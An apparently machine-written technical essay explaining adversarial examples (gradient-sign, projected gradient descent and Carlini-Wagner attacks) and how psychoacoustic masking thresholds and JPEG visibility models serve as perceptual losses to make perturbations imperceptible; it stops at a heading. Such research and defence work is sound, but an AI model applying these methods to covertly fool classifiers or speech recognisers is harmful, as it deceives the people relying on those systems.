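# Perceptual loss functions from audio codecs and image processing, and their use in adversarial examples

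## Adversarial perturbations and how their size is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, or a specific answer that the attacker has chosen. The input can be a photograph, a voice recording or anything else that a computer stores as numbers. The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original. Much of the research concerns perturbations that people don't notice. In the best-known case, an image classifier labels an altered photograph of a panda as a "gibbon", though people still see a panda.

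To produce such a perturbation, an attacker needs to measure how noticeable a change is. Engineers had needed such measures long before for audio and image codecs, the programs that compress sound and pictures into formats such as MP3 and JPEG. Codecs save space by discarding detail, and they use a numerical model of what people notice to put the resulting errors where listeners and viewers are unlikely to detect them. A perceptual metric is a formula or network that scores how different two signals seem to people. A perceptual loss is such a metric, or a penalty derived from it, that an optimiser minimises. Programs that generate adversarial examples originally measured a perturbation by its pixel values alone, and many still do, but researchers eventually added perceptual losses to some of them.

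### Gradient descent on the input

An image classifier is a function that takes two sets of numbers as input, the image and the network's weights. The image consists of a brightness value between 0 and 1 for each colour channel of each pixel. During training, a program measures the network's error with a loss function, calculates the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. These rates together form the gradient, and backpropagation computes them layer by layer, starting from the output.

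An attack uses the same procedure but changes the pixel values instead of the weights. The program computes the slope, with respect to each pixel value, of a loss that is low when the model gives the answer the attacker wants. It then changes the pixel values slightly to lower the loss, recomputes the slopes and repeats until the model's answer changes.

This requires the attacker to have the model's architecture and weights, which researchers call the white-box assumption. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, defended it as realistic because an attacker without access can train a substitute model, attack that, and use the result against the hidden model. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong answer, such as "gibbon" or, with a speech recogniser, a chosen sentence. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer.

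The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, kept only the sign of each slope and moved every pixel value by the same small amount ε:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights and J the training loss, so the step changes the image in a direction that increases the loss for the correct label. A targeted version instead subtracts the gradient of the loss for the target label. An ε of only 0.007 was enough for the panda image, which corresponds to the smallest change that an 8-bit image file can record.

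Changes this small matter because their effects can add up across the many values in an input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A linear model multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights all have the same size m, some positive and some negative, shifting every value by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by 150,528 × 8/255 × m, or about 4,722m. If the signs of the shifts are random, most of the contributions cancel and the total typically changes by about 12m. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same build-up to occur.

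*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which gave adversarial examples their name, compared adversarial perturbations with random noise on handwritten digits. Perturbations optimised against one small network, with an average size of 0.058 per pixel on the 0-to-1 scale, made it misclassify every digit, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no misclassifications. In another comparison, noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits still left about half of them correctly classified. The direction of a perturbation affects the model's output far more than its size does. Attackers limit the size to make the change hard for people to notice.

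### Penalty and constraint

Szegedy and colleagues stated the task as a search for the smallest perturbation that makes the model return the target label. Gradient descent cannot work on that statement directly, because a label jumps from one class to the next and has no slope in between. Attacks therefore replace the condition on the label with the attack loss, and combine that loss with a measure of distance in one of two ways. Write δ for the perturbation, ℓ for the attack loss and D for the distance between the two images. The penalty form adds the terms together:

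$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \ell(x+\delta) + \lambda\, D(x,\, x+\delta)$$

The constraint form sets a ceiling on the distance:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \ell(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x,\, x+\delta) \le \varepsilon$$

In both, x + δ has to remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

In the penalty form, λ sets how heavily distance is penalised, and the attacker has to find a value that works. Carlini and Wagner weight the attack loss instead. They minimise D + c·f, where the attack loss f is zero or below exactly when the model returns the target, so a large c has the same effect as a small λ. On handwritten digits, their attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but in the latter case the perturbations were larger than necessary. They therefore search for the smallest c that works for each image.

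The ceiling ε in the constraint form is the perturbation budget, the largest perturbation that the attack may use. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, solve this form with projected gradient descent. After each step along the gradient, the program replaces any image outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. When the budget caps the change to each value, the program only has to clip each value to its permitted range. As a defence, they train networks on the worst perturbations that this search finds within the budget.

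Whether an attack penalizes the size of a perturbation or constrains it affects how visible the perturbation is. A penalty attack ends near the smallest perturbation that works for each image. The constraint form doesn't reward perturbations for staying well below the size limit, so the search tends to produce ones close to it. This makes the constraint form convenient for comparing models at a fixed perturbation size, but worse for stealth unless the limit is based on a good measure of what people notice.

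D can be any measure of difference, and the rest of the attack can stay much the same. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) runs one attack with each of four measures: two pixel norms, a colour-difference formula and LPIPS, which is a distance between the internal activations that a neural network produces for two images. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) defines its perturbation budget entirely in terms of LPIPS.

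### Pixel norms

The usual occupant of the slot is a pixel norm, a measure that depends on the changes in pixel values and on nothing else. The general formula, with i running over all the values in the image, is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With p = 2 this is the root of the summed squares, the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. The L2 norm can stay small even if a great many values change, as long as each changes only slightly. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and in the limit the L∞ norm is simply that largest change. A budget in L∞ lets the attacker alter every pixel, each by up to the same amount. The L0 norm is a count of the altered pixels, however drastic each alteration is. (Some papers count colour values instead of pixels, so their figures can be up to three times higher.)

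An optimiser that follows slopes needs D to have slopes, and two of these three norms cause trouble. The L0 count does not move while an altered pixel changes from one wrong value to another, and then jumps when the pixel returns exactly to its original value. Carlini and Wagner got round this by running their L2 attack, freezing the pixel whose change contributed least to the result, and repeating with the remaining pixels until the attack failed. The L∞ norm has a slope only for the single largest change. When the program reduced that one, another grew past it, and the search swung back and forth between poor solutions. Their remedy was a substitute penalty on every change above a threshold τ,

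$$\sum_i \max(\delta_i - \tau,\, 0),$$

with τ coming down by a tenth whenever all the changes fitted under it.

Perceptual metrics bring the same difficulty, and some are hard to optimise even though they are differentiable everywhere. In *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya wanted to limit the perturbation's size using SSIM, an image score that compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. The resulting problem was not convex and could become intractable, so they split the score into two parts with better mathematical properties and constrained each separately. In such cases the optimiser works on a substitute for the metric, and the result matches human judgement only as well as the substitute does.

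### Equal norms, different pictures

Two perturbations can have the same size in every Lp norm and still look different. For example, if no value in the 224 by 224 colour image lies within 8/255 of either end of the scale, one perturbation could add 8/255 to every value, and another could add or subtract 8/255 at random, with equal probability, for each value. Both have an L2 norm of √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12.2. They also agree in every other Lp norm, because the formula uses only the absolute size of each change. The first perturbation makes the image slightly brighter, and the second adds coloured grain.

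By contrast, hardly anyone would notice a third alteration, although its L2 norm is more than twice that of the grain. The image is black on the left and white on the right, and the alteration shifts it one pixel to the right. One column of 224 pixels changes from white to black, so 672 values (three per pixel) change by the full range of the scale, and the L2 norm is √672, about 25.9.

| Alteration of a 224 × 224 colour image | Pixels altered (L0) | L2 | L∞ | What a viewer sees |
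|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 8/255 to every value | 50,176 | 12.2 | 0.031 | Slightly brighter picture |
| Add or subtract 8/255 at random | 50,176 | 12.2 | 0.031 | Grain |
| Shift a black-and-white edge by one pixel | 224 | 25.9 | 1 | Almost nothing |

The position of a change, like its sign, does not affect the norms. *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI* (Ho and Wookey, 2020) reproduces two photographs with the same amount of noise, placed over a smooth sky in one and over rough rocks in the other. The noise stands out against the sky but is mostly invisible against the rocks. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), viewers noticed changes around a cat's eyes sooner than equally large changes at scattered points.

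Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that when D is a pixel norm, a limit on D is neither necessary nor sufficient for similarity. It would be necessary if every image that people find similar to the original fell within the limit, and sufficient if every image within the limit looked similar. To show that it is not necessary, they slightly shifted or rotated photographs 32 pixels square. The results still looked like the originals, although at least 3,010 of their 3,072 values had changed and the L2 distance was at least 15.83, out of a possible 55.43. An attack with a norm budget never finds such images, and a defence trained within the budget gives no protection against them.

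Sharif and colleagues showed that a small norm does not guarantee that an altered image looks the same to people, who often misread digits altered within limits that earlier papers had used. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) then presented small-norm changes that alter the label people give but not the model's answer. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) describes a simple way to get the same effect by removing a few important edges or corners from an image. Sharif and colleagues cautioned that although a norm limit permits visible changes, the attacks already published under such limits were not necessarily visible, because the limit is not the only thing that determines what changes an attack algorithm makes.

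A tiny perturbation budget is enough for an attacker when the model does not resist small perturbations. Carlini and Wagner could give a large photograph any label they liked by altering only the lowest bit of each value, a change no viewer will detect under any measure. An attacker needs larger changes against networks that resist small ones, such as those trained in the manner of Mądry and colleagues, and a norm does not distinguish the conspicuous large changes from the harmless ones. A better D would be most useful in those cases.

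Carlini and Wagner called norms "reasonable approximations of human perceptual distance", but said that no distance metric captures human similarity perfectly. They did not judge which metric was best, and left constructing and testing a good one to future work. Mądry and colleagues also named fuller notions of perceptual similarity as a direction for research. Sen and colleagues later surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms. Half of those used norms because other papers did, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match perception, and the rest offered no justification. Researchers still work with norms, for instance in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), and they have decent reasons to, since norms take little compute and make results comparable across papers.

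### Just-noticeable differences and forced choices

Researchers need data on what people detect to show that one measure tracks perception better than another. The basic unit is the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that people detect at a stated rate under stated conditions. It depends a good deal on the screen, the viewing distance, the time allowed, and whether the original is there for comparison. In one method, used by Sen and colleagues, participants strengthen a perturbation step by step with the arrow keys and stop when the image becomes just noticeably different. This is quick, but the result depends on what each participant takes "just noticeably" to mean, so a cautious person will stop later than a bold one with the same eyesight.

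In a two-alternative forced choice test, the observer cannot answer "I can't tell". Each trial presents two items, such as the original and the altered image in random order, and the observer must pick the altered one. Guessing gives 50 per cent correct on average. Experimenters often set the threshold at 75 per cent, the expected score of an observer who detects the change on half the trials and guesses on the rest. Short tests can still give misleading scores by chance, since an observer who guesses on 100 trials has about a 3 per cent chance of getting 60 or more right. Informal inspection gives no score to compare with chance, but it is common in this literature. Ho and Wookey, for example, served as their own viewers.

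Researchers also use the same format to ask other questions. To grade a perceptual metric, they show observers a reference and two altered versions, ask which version is closer to the reference, and count how often the metric's choice matches theirs. Other studies ask which of two images people prefer, as in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), where the ideal result for an attack is that viewers choose the adversarial image half the time. An attack can reach that rate with a plainly visible change if the altered image looks as natural as the original. To count as imperceptible, the change must pass a harder test, in which observers try to pick out the altered image from the original and do no better than chance.

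## Audio codecs and the threshold of hearing

Uncompressed CD audio takes up 1,411,200 bits per second, but an MP3 file of the same music at 128,000 bits per second sounds nearly identical. To save space, the encoder splits the sound into frequency components and rounds the strength of each one. The rounding errors become quantisation noise during playback, which no codec can avoid at such low bit rates. Designers use a psychoacoustic model, a set of formulas fitted to the results of listening experiments, to find the frequencies and moments where listeners won't detect the noise.

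### The threshold in quiet

The faintest sound that a person can detect in silence depends on its frequency. To measure this threshold in quiet, experimenters play a pure tone, vary its level until the listener can only just hear it, and repeat the procedure at other frequencies. They give the levels in decibels (dB), a scale on which every 10 dB means ten times the power and 0 dB is close to the faintest audible tone at middle frequencies. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, approximate the average result, in decibels, with the formula

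$$T_q(f) = 3.64\,f^{-0.8} - 6.5\,e^{-0.6\,(f-3.3)^2} + 10^{-3} f^4$$

where f is the frequency in kilohertz. This gives 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3.4 dB at 1 kHz, −5 dB at 3.3 kHz and 66 dB at 16 kHz. Hearing is most sensitive near 3 kHz, partly because the ear canal resonates there. An encoder can drop any component that lies below this curve.

### Critical bands and masking

Most of the reduction in data comes from masking, the reduced ability to notice a weak signal when a stronger, similar one is present. In 1940 Harvey Fletcher, a physicist at Bell Labs, described an experiment in which listeners tried to hear a tone in the middle of a band of noise. As he widened the band, the tone had to be louder for people to hear it, until the band reached a width now called the critical band. Noise further from the tone in frequency made no difference.

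Eberhard Zwicker and colleagues found a similar limit in judgements of loudness. A band of noise with constant total power sounds equally loud at any width up to about one critical band, and louder beyond that. Zwicker later divided the audible range into 24 such bands and named the unit the Bark, after the physicist Heinrich Barkhausen. A critical band is about 100 Hz wide at low frequencies and about a fifth of its centre frequency above 500 Hz. Qin and colleagues convert a frequency in kilohertz to Barks with

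$$b(f) = 13\arctan(0.76 f) + 3.5\arctan\!\big((f/7.5)^2\big)$$

Zwicker also measured how masking spreads beyond the critical band. He fixed a narrow band of noise at one frequency and recorded how loud a test tone had to be at many other frequencies for listeners to hear it. The curve peaks at the frequency of the noise. It falls steeply towards lower frequencies and more gently towards higher ones, and the gentle side flattens as the noise gets louder. Narrow noise is a better masker than a tone here because two tones close together produce beats, a regular fluctuation in loudness that reveals the weaker tone.

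Much of this is due to how the inner ear works. Sound entering the cochlea, the spiral organ that converts vibrations into nerve signals, sets off a wave along the basilar membrane, a strip of tissue about 32 millimetres long. Georg von Békésy observed these waves in cochleas from human cadavers and found that each frequency moves the membrane most at its own place, with high frequencies peaking near the entrance and low ones near the far end. One Bark corresponds to about 1.3 millimetres of the membrane. When two sounds peak within the same short stretch, the nerve fibres there are already responding to the stronger one, so the weaker one changes their response very little.

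Masking also extends in time. A loud sound can hide faint sounds that occur up to about 100 milliseconds after it stops or about 20 milliseconds before it starts. It can hide an earlier sound because the ear takes time to process a faint sound, and a loud one that follows soon enough can overtake it.

### From a spectrum to a masking threshold

An MPEG-type psychoacoustic model turns these measurements into a masking threshold, the level at each frequency and moment below which an added sound should be inaudible. The version that Qin and colleagues use first cuts the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, one starting every 512 samples. A Fourier transform then gives the power at each frequency in each window. The recording doesn't determine how loudly it will be played, so Qin and colleagues assume a level by setting the strongest component to 96 dB.

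Next, the program finds the maskers. These are local peaks in the spectrum that lie above the threshold in quiet and are the strongest components within half a Bark. The standard MPEG model separates tonal maskers from noise-like ones, because noise masks more effectively than a tone. Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a tone, which makes their thresholds lower than they need to be, so a sound kept below them is less likely to be heard.

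Each masker then raises the threshold around it by an amount that depends on the distance in Barks. Let P be the masker's level in decibels, b its position on the Bark scale and Δ the distance from the masker to the frequency in question, positive for higher frequencies. The masker's own threshold is

$$T = P - 6.025 - 0.275\,b + S(\Delta)$$

and S, the spreading function, has two slopes:

$$S(\Delta) = \begin{cases} 27\,\Delta & \Delta \le 0 \\ \big(-27 + 0.37\max(P-40,\,0)\big)\,\Delta & \Delta > 0 \end{cases}$$

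Finally, the program converts the thresholds from all the maskers and the threshold in quiet from decibels to power, adds them at each frequency, and converts the sum back to decibels. Two maskers that each produce a threshold of 40 dB at some frequency therefore give a combined threshold of 43 dB there.

### A 70 dB tone at 1 kHz

A 70 dB tone at 1 kHz lies at 8.51 Barks. The two constant terms subtract 6.025 + 0.275 × 8.51, or 8.4 dB, so the threshold at 1 kHz is 61.6 dB. One Bark below the tone, at about 850 Hz, the spreading function subtracts another 27 dB, which leaves 34.6 dB. Above the tone, the slope is −27 + 0.37 × 30, or −15.9 dB per Bark, so the threshold one Bark above, at about 1,170 Hz, is 45.7 dB. The threshold in quiet is only 3 or 4 dB at these frequencies and adds almost nothing. A 40 dB sound would therefore be inaudible at 1,170 Hz but audible at 850 Hz.

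| Level of the 1 kHz tone | Masking threshold at 850 Hz | At 1 kHz | At 1,170 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 4.6 dB | 31.6 dB | 4.6 dB |
| 70 dB | 34.6 dB | 61.6 dB | 45.7 dB |
| 90 dB | 54.6 dB | 81.6 dB | 73.1 dB |

The asymmetry comes from the direction in which the wave travels. A 1 kHz wave passes and moves the parts of the membrane that respond to higher frequencies before it reaches the part that responds to 1 kHz. It dies out soon after its peak, so it hardly disturbs the parts for lower frequencies. Raising the level of the tone increases the movement along the way relative to the peak, and the formula reproduces this by making the upper slope shallower with each decibel above 40. At 40 dB or less, the two slopes are the same.

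### Dividing up the bits

The encoder now has to keep the quantisation noise under the threshold with a limited number of bits. Kim and Skoglund (2024), in *Neural Speech and Audio Coding*, describe the rule that MP3 and its successor AAC use. For each frequency band, the signal-to-mask ratio is the level of the signal minus the masking threshold, and the signal-to-noise ratio is the level of the signal minus that of the noise. The difference between the two is the noise-to-mask ratio:

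$$\mathrm{NMR} = \mathrm{SMR} - \mathrm{SNR} = N - M$$

The noise-to-mask ratio in each band is N − M, where N is the noise level and M is the masking threshold, both in decibels. The noise should be inaudible in any band where this ratio is negative. The encoder gives bits to the band with the highest ratio, recalculates the ratios, and repeats until no bits are left.

Each extra bit halves the size of the rounding step and lowers the noise by about 6 dB. In a rough calculation for the 70 dB tone, one bit would put the noise at 64 dB, above the 61.6 dB threshold, and two bits would put it at 58 dB, below the threshold. But the noise spreads over the whole band, and half a Bark below the tone the threshold is only 48.1 dB. Getting below that takes four bits, far fewer than the 16 that a CD uses for every sample. If the bits run out while some ratios are still positive, listeners may hear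 the noise, but the procedure will have reduced the largest ratios first.

### Pre-echo

The calculation can fail when a sound starts suddenly. Each frequency component represents a wave that spans the whole window, so rounding it produces an error that lasts just as long. Suppose a castanet clicks after 40 milliseconds of silence, near the end of a 46-millisecond window. The click dominates the window's spectrum and raises the masking threshold, so the encoder allows a lot of noise, which the decoder spreads over the whole window, including the silence. The click masks the noise in only about the last 20 milliseconds of the silence. Listeners hear the earlier noise as a short hiss before the click, which engineers call pre-echo.

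Shorter windows reduce the problem. AAC normally uses windows of 2,048 samples and switches to 256, or about 6 milliseconds, when it detects a sudden onset. But a short window separates frequencies less well, and the masking threshold depends on that separation. *Lightweight Neural Prediction for MDCT-Based Perceptual Audio Coding* (Abate, Soule and Bosi, 2026) reports that, without the added predictor, its codec's average noise-to-mask ratio worsened from −18.1 dB with windows of 2,048 samples to −15.6 dB with windows of 512, at the same bit rate on the same 70 recordings.

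### From placing noise to penalising it

An encoder of this kind can use the threshold to allocate bits without calculating how a tiny change in the sound would affect the threshold or the noise. Training a network by gradient descent requires that calculation, so a programmer has to turn the threshold into a loss with usable gradients. The simplest way is to penalise only the part of an error that rises above the threshold.

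Zhen, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Psychoacoustic Calibration of Loss Functions for Efficient End-to-End Neural Audio Coding*, did this for a neural codec, in which one network compresses the sound and another reconstructs it. With n as the power of the reconstruction error and m as the power of the masking threshold at frequency f, one of their losses is

$$L = \max_f \Big( \max\big(n_f/m_f - 1,\; 0\big) \Big)$$

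In the example of the 70 dB tone, a 40 dB error at 1,170 Hz adds nothing to this loss, so minimising the loss does not require reducing that error. The same error at 850 Hz is 5.4 dB above the threshold and gives a loss of about 2.4. The outer maximum selects the frequency where the error most exceeds the threshold, so each training step targets the error there, much as an MP3 encoder gives its next bit to the worst band. The program computes the threshold from the original recording and then holds it fixed, so training doesn't have to differentiate the search for maskers, which would be hard because the search has abrupt jumps. Attacks on speech recognisers can use a similar penalty to keep a perturbation under the threshold.

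Zhen and colleagues combined this loss with a gentler one that multiplies the squared error at each frequency by a weight:

$$w_f = \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\text{signal power}}{\text{threshold power}} + 1\right)$$

A component 8.4 dB above the threshold gets a weight of about 0.9, and one 20 dB below it gets about 0.004. The weights steer the network towards the parts of the sound that people can hear, but the remaining error may still be audible. Where a weight is small, the error can grow until it passes the threshold, and the first loss is meant to catch such cases.

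They trained their codecs on 1,000 clips of commercial music and tested them on ten audio experts, one of whom they later excluded. The experts took a MUSHRA test, in which listeners rate several versions of a recording from 0 to 100 without being told which one is the unprocessed original. With the weights, a codec at 64 kilobits per second scored about as well as one twice as large at 79 kilobits per second that had trained without them. Kim and Skoglund report that adding the threshold loss raised the score by about 6 points; Kim was also an author of the original study. MP3 still did better at 64 kilobits per second, but at 112 the two were similar and both came close to the original. The test was small, with nine listeners and 13 songs, but the comparison among their own codecs is fair because these shared an architecture and differed mainly in their losses and sizes.

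### A network that imitates MP3

Ananthabhotla, Ewert and Paradiso (2019), in *Towards a Perceptual Loss*, had tried an approach that needs no formula for the threshold. An MP3 encoder already removes much of what people can't hear, so if the original and a network's output both pass through the encoder before they are compared, the differences it removes no longer count. A real encoder has no usable gradient, so they trained a neural network on 10,000 music tracks to imitate an MP3 encoder running at 16 kilobits per second. Their loss compares the two sounds after the imitation has processed them, and also compares the activations inside the imitating network.

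The researchers made two versions of the loss, one working on spectrograms (the strength of each frequency over time) and one on the raw waveform. They trained a small network with each version to compress and restore music, and compared the results with those of two networks trained on ordinary losses. Fourteen people from the researchers' institutions heard pairs of five-second excerpts from five tracks and chose the one with better sound quality, or answered that they didn't know.

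| Version | Share of comparisons in which listeners preferred it |
|---|---|
| Original recording | 0.65 |
| Trained on waveform error | 0.20 |
| Trained on waveform and spectrogram error | 0.46 |
| Trained with the imitation MP3, spectrogram version | 0.68 |
| Trained with the imitation MP3, waveform version | 0.13 |

The spectrogram version did about as well as the original, and listeners who heard the two together answered "I don't know" 92 per cent of the time. The waveform version did worse than the simplest baseline. The researchers attributed this to a poorer imitation, because they had too little computing power to make a better one.

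It's not clear how much of the success came from masking. The network trained with the spectrogram version also had a smaller error by the ordinary signal-to-noise measure, and Ananthabhotla and colleagues suspected that comparing internal activations may have made training work better. A control that compared activations from a network with no connection to MP3 would have helped to settle this. The researchers had also filtered out everything above 3 kHz from the music, to suit the imitation and simplify the task. When they allowed a wider range of frequencies, the spectrogram loss produced audible clicks. An MP3 encoder at 16 kilobits per second also removes a lot that people can hear, so a loss built on it will ignore some audible errors.

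### Losses in later neural codecs

Neither approach became standard. *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis* (2025) trains its codec with a more typical mixture of loss terms. The most heavily weighted term compares spectrograms on the mel scale, which, like the Bark scale, represents low frequencies in finer detail. Other terms come from discriminators, which are networks trained to tell decoded sound from real recordings while the codec is trained to make them fail. (Researchers call this an adversarial loss, though it has nothing to do with adversarial examples.) The mixture contains no masking threshold, so it does not explicitly allow for errors that a louder neighbouring sound would hide. *Toward a Sparse and Interpretable Audio Codec* (2025) calls perceptual audio losses "an under-explored area" and suggests that developers often add discriminators to make up for spectrograms that measure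 the wrong things.

Other parts of these systems still use psychoacoustics. *Multi-band Frequency Reconstruction for Neural Psychoacoustic Coding* (2025) uses it to guide how a neural codec divides the sound into frequency bands. *A High Fidelity and Low Complexity Neural Audio Coding* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) handles the highest frequencies with conventional signal processing and adds a perceptual loss to improve harmonics. *Narrowband Voice Communication Using Streaming Neural Compression* (2026) includes a loss on mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compact description of the spectrum's overall shape. Abate and colleagues keep the whole conventional codec, including its masking threshold, and add a small network that predicts the next block of sound. Although they train the network on plain squared error, it improves the average noise-to-mask ratio from −15.6 to −19.3 dB, because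 better predictions leave less for the encoder to round.

One likely reason for the shift is that many neural codecs work at very low bit rates, where they can't keep their errors below the threshold, so their developers care more about how natural the audible errors sound. Masking is still useful for hiding a deliberate signal in a recording. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) embeds an identifying mark in audio and penalises changes more heavily at the times and frequencies where the original is weak. This is much cruder than a full masking model, but it also pushes the mark towards louder parts of the sound, where it is harder to hear.

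### Quality scores

PEAQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Audio Quality) and PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) also use models of hearing. Engineers designed PEAQ mainly to grade audio codecs and PESQ to grade telephone networks and speech codecs. Each compares a degraded recording with the original and produces a single number that predicts how listeners would rate it, whereas a masking threshold gives a separate limit for every frequency and moment. A good PESQ score doesn't mean that a perturbation is inaudible, because people can rate speech highly even when they hear a faint hiss behind it.

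These scores are also awkward to use as losses. Ananthabhotla and colleagues point out that they are typically not differentiable and may not work for distortions their designers did not anticipate. Other researchers have estimated the gradient of PESQ at every training step, which made training much slower. Zhen and colleagues also note that PESQ does not reliably match listeners' judgements of audio quality.

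Neural codecs distort audio in new ways, so researchers have had to recheck the metrics that score audio quality. *Assessing speech quality metrics for evaluation of neural audio codecs* (2025) compares 45 metrics, including PESQ, with listeners' ratings of 17 codec settings. Listeners' ratings are noisy too. *Evaluating Objective Speech Quality Metrics for Neural Audio Codecs* (2025) reports a MUSHRA test that excluded anyone who rated the hidden original below 90 in at least two of 11 trials, which left only 11 people in the speech test.

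### Limits of the masking threshold

The threshold of hearing describes an average listener, and some people hear better than average. It is also the level at which listeners detect a sound a set fraction of the time, so some will still sometimes detect a sound slightly below it.

Neither a codec designer nor an attacker controls the playback volume, so the volume a model assumes may be wrong. Suppose the model allows noise that would play at 3 dB near 1 kHz, just under the threshold in quiet. A listener who turns the volume up by 10 dB raises the noise to 13 dB and may hear it in a silent passage. Turning the volume down makes noise that relies on the threshold in quiet less likely to be heard, but it also changes the masking, because the upper slope of the spreading function depends on the level of the masker.

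The experiments behind the formulas mostly used single tones and steady bands of noise, whereas speech and music contain many maskers that change constantly. Adding up their separate thresholds is an approximation. A listener can also detect a weak tone indirectly, when it beats against a strong one or combines with it in the ear to produce a third tone at another frequency, where there may be nothing to mask it. The basic MPEG model that Zhen and colleagues use leaves out temporal masking, and they expected a more complete model to give better results.

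Codec designers have dealt with such errors by running many rounds of listening tests and adjusting their models by hand, as Kim and Skoglund describe. Their encoders also don't search for mistakes in the model, but an optimiser that minimises a masking loss can exploit them. Wherever the formula sets the threshold too high, it can leave an audible error without increasing the loss.

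## Image compression and the threshold of visibility

A JPEG encoder compresses an image much as an MP3 encoder compresses sound. It splits small blocks of the image into frequency components and rounds the strength of each one, more coarsely where people are less likely to see the error. In an image, a frequency component is a pattern of light and dark stripes or checks. Gradual changes, such as a sky that brightens towards the horizon, consist mostly of low spatial frequencies, and fine detail such as grass contains high ones.

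### JPEG's blocks and quantisation matrix

The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, set out the JPEG format in *Information technology* (ITU, 1992). The encoder works on one channel of the image at a time. It subtracts 128 from each value, so that the usual range of 0 to 255 is centred near zero, and cuts the channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It then applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block:

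$$S_{vu} = \tfrac14\, C_u C_v \sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} s_{yx}\,\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\,\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

Here, s is the value of the pixel in column x and row y. The indices u and v run from 0 to 7 and count the half-cycles of the pattern across and down the block. C is 1/√2 when its index is zero and 1 otherwise. There are 64 coefficients, one for each pattern, and adding the patterns in these proportions reconstructs the block. The coefficient for u = v = 0, called the DC coefficient, is eight times the block's average value.

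The encoder next divides each coefficient by a step size from an 8 by 8 table, the quantisation matrix, and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. This rounding loses detail. The decoder multiplies the rounded number by the same step size. A coefficient of 37 with a step of 10 becomes 4 and comes back as 40, an error of 3. With a step of 61 it becomes 1 and comes back as 61, an error of 24. A coefficient of 25 with a step of 61 becomes 0, and its pattern disappears from the block. The error is never more than half the step. Large steps turn many coefficients into zeros, which take up very little space.

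The standard has no default matrix. Applications choose their own to suit their images, display devices and viewing conditions, and a complete JPEG file includes the matrix so that any decoder can reverse the division. The standard includes two example matrices based on visibility experiments. The first row of the brightness matrix is 16, 11, 10, 16, 24, 40, 51, 61, and most of the steps for the finest diagonal patterns are around 100. According to the standard, halving all the steps usually makes the picture nearly indistinguishable from the source. It includes a warning that the examples may not suit a particular application, but programmers have used them anyway. FFmpeg, a free video program, includes them in the source code of its *MJPEG quantization tables* under the label "std".

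### Contrast sensitivity

To choose the steps better, an engineer needs to know how strong each pattern must be before people see it. Vision scientists measure a pattern's strength by its contrast, which is the difference between its peak and average brightness, divided by the average. Contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the lowest contrast that people can detect, so if that threshold is 1 per cent, the sensitivity is 100.

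Sensitivity depends on spatial frequency, measured in cycles per degree of visual angle. (A degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length.) Sensitivity is highest at a few cycles per degree and declines at lower and higher frequencies. Beyond about 60 cycles per degree, people can't see stripes at any contrast.

Because the frequency is measured in cycles per degree of visual angle, it changes with viewing distance. JPEG's finest horizontal pattern has seven half-cycles in eight pixels. When the screen is far enough away that 32 pixels span one degree, this is 14 cycles per degree. At twice the distance it is 28, where the eye is much less sensitive, and at half the distance it is 7. The person who makes an image file doesn't control the viewing distance, just as the maker of a recording doesn't control the volume. Visibility also depends on the display. *A visual detection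 model for DCT coefficient quantization* (Ahumada and Watson, 1994) lists the display's brightness, the size and shape of its pixels, and stray light on the screen among the conditions that its model has to include.

The thresholds come from long sessions with few people. In *DCT Basis Function Visibility*, Watson, Solomon and colleagues (1994) had observers watch a uniform grey screen for two time intervals and say which one contained a faint DCT pattern, shown for about half a second. A program adjusted the contrast over 64 trials to find the level at which the observer was right 82 per cent of the time. The researchers tested 30 of the 64 patterns at up to three viewing distances. Five observers took part, including some of the researchers, and only one completed the set at the greatest distance.

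They then fitted a parabola to the results, with sensitivity and frequency both on logarithmic scales. It peaks at about 3.7 cycles per degree, and the fit lowers sensitivity for patterns that vary both across and down the block. Its typical error was 2.9 dB, so a predicted threshold would often be off by about 40 per cent, even for the people whose data went into the curve.

### Watson's model

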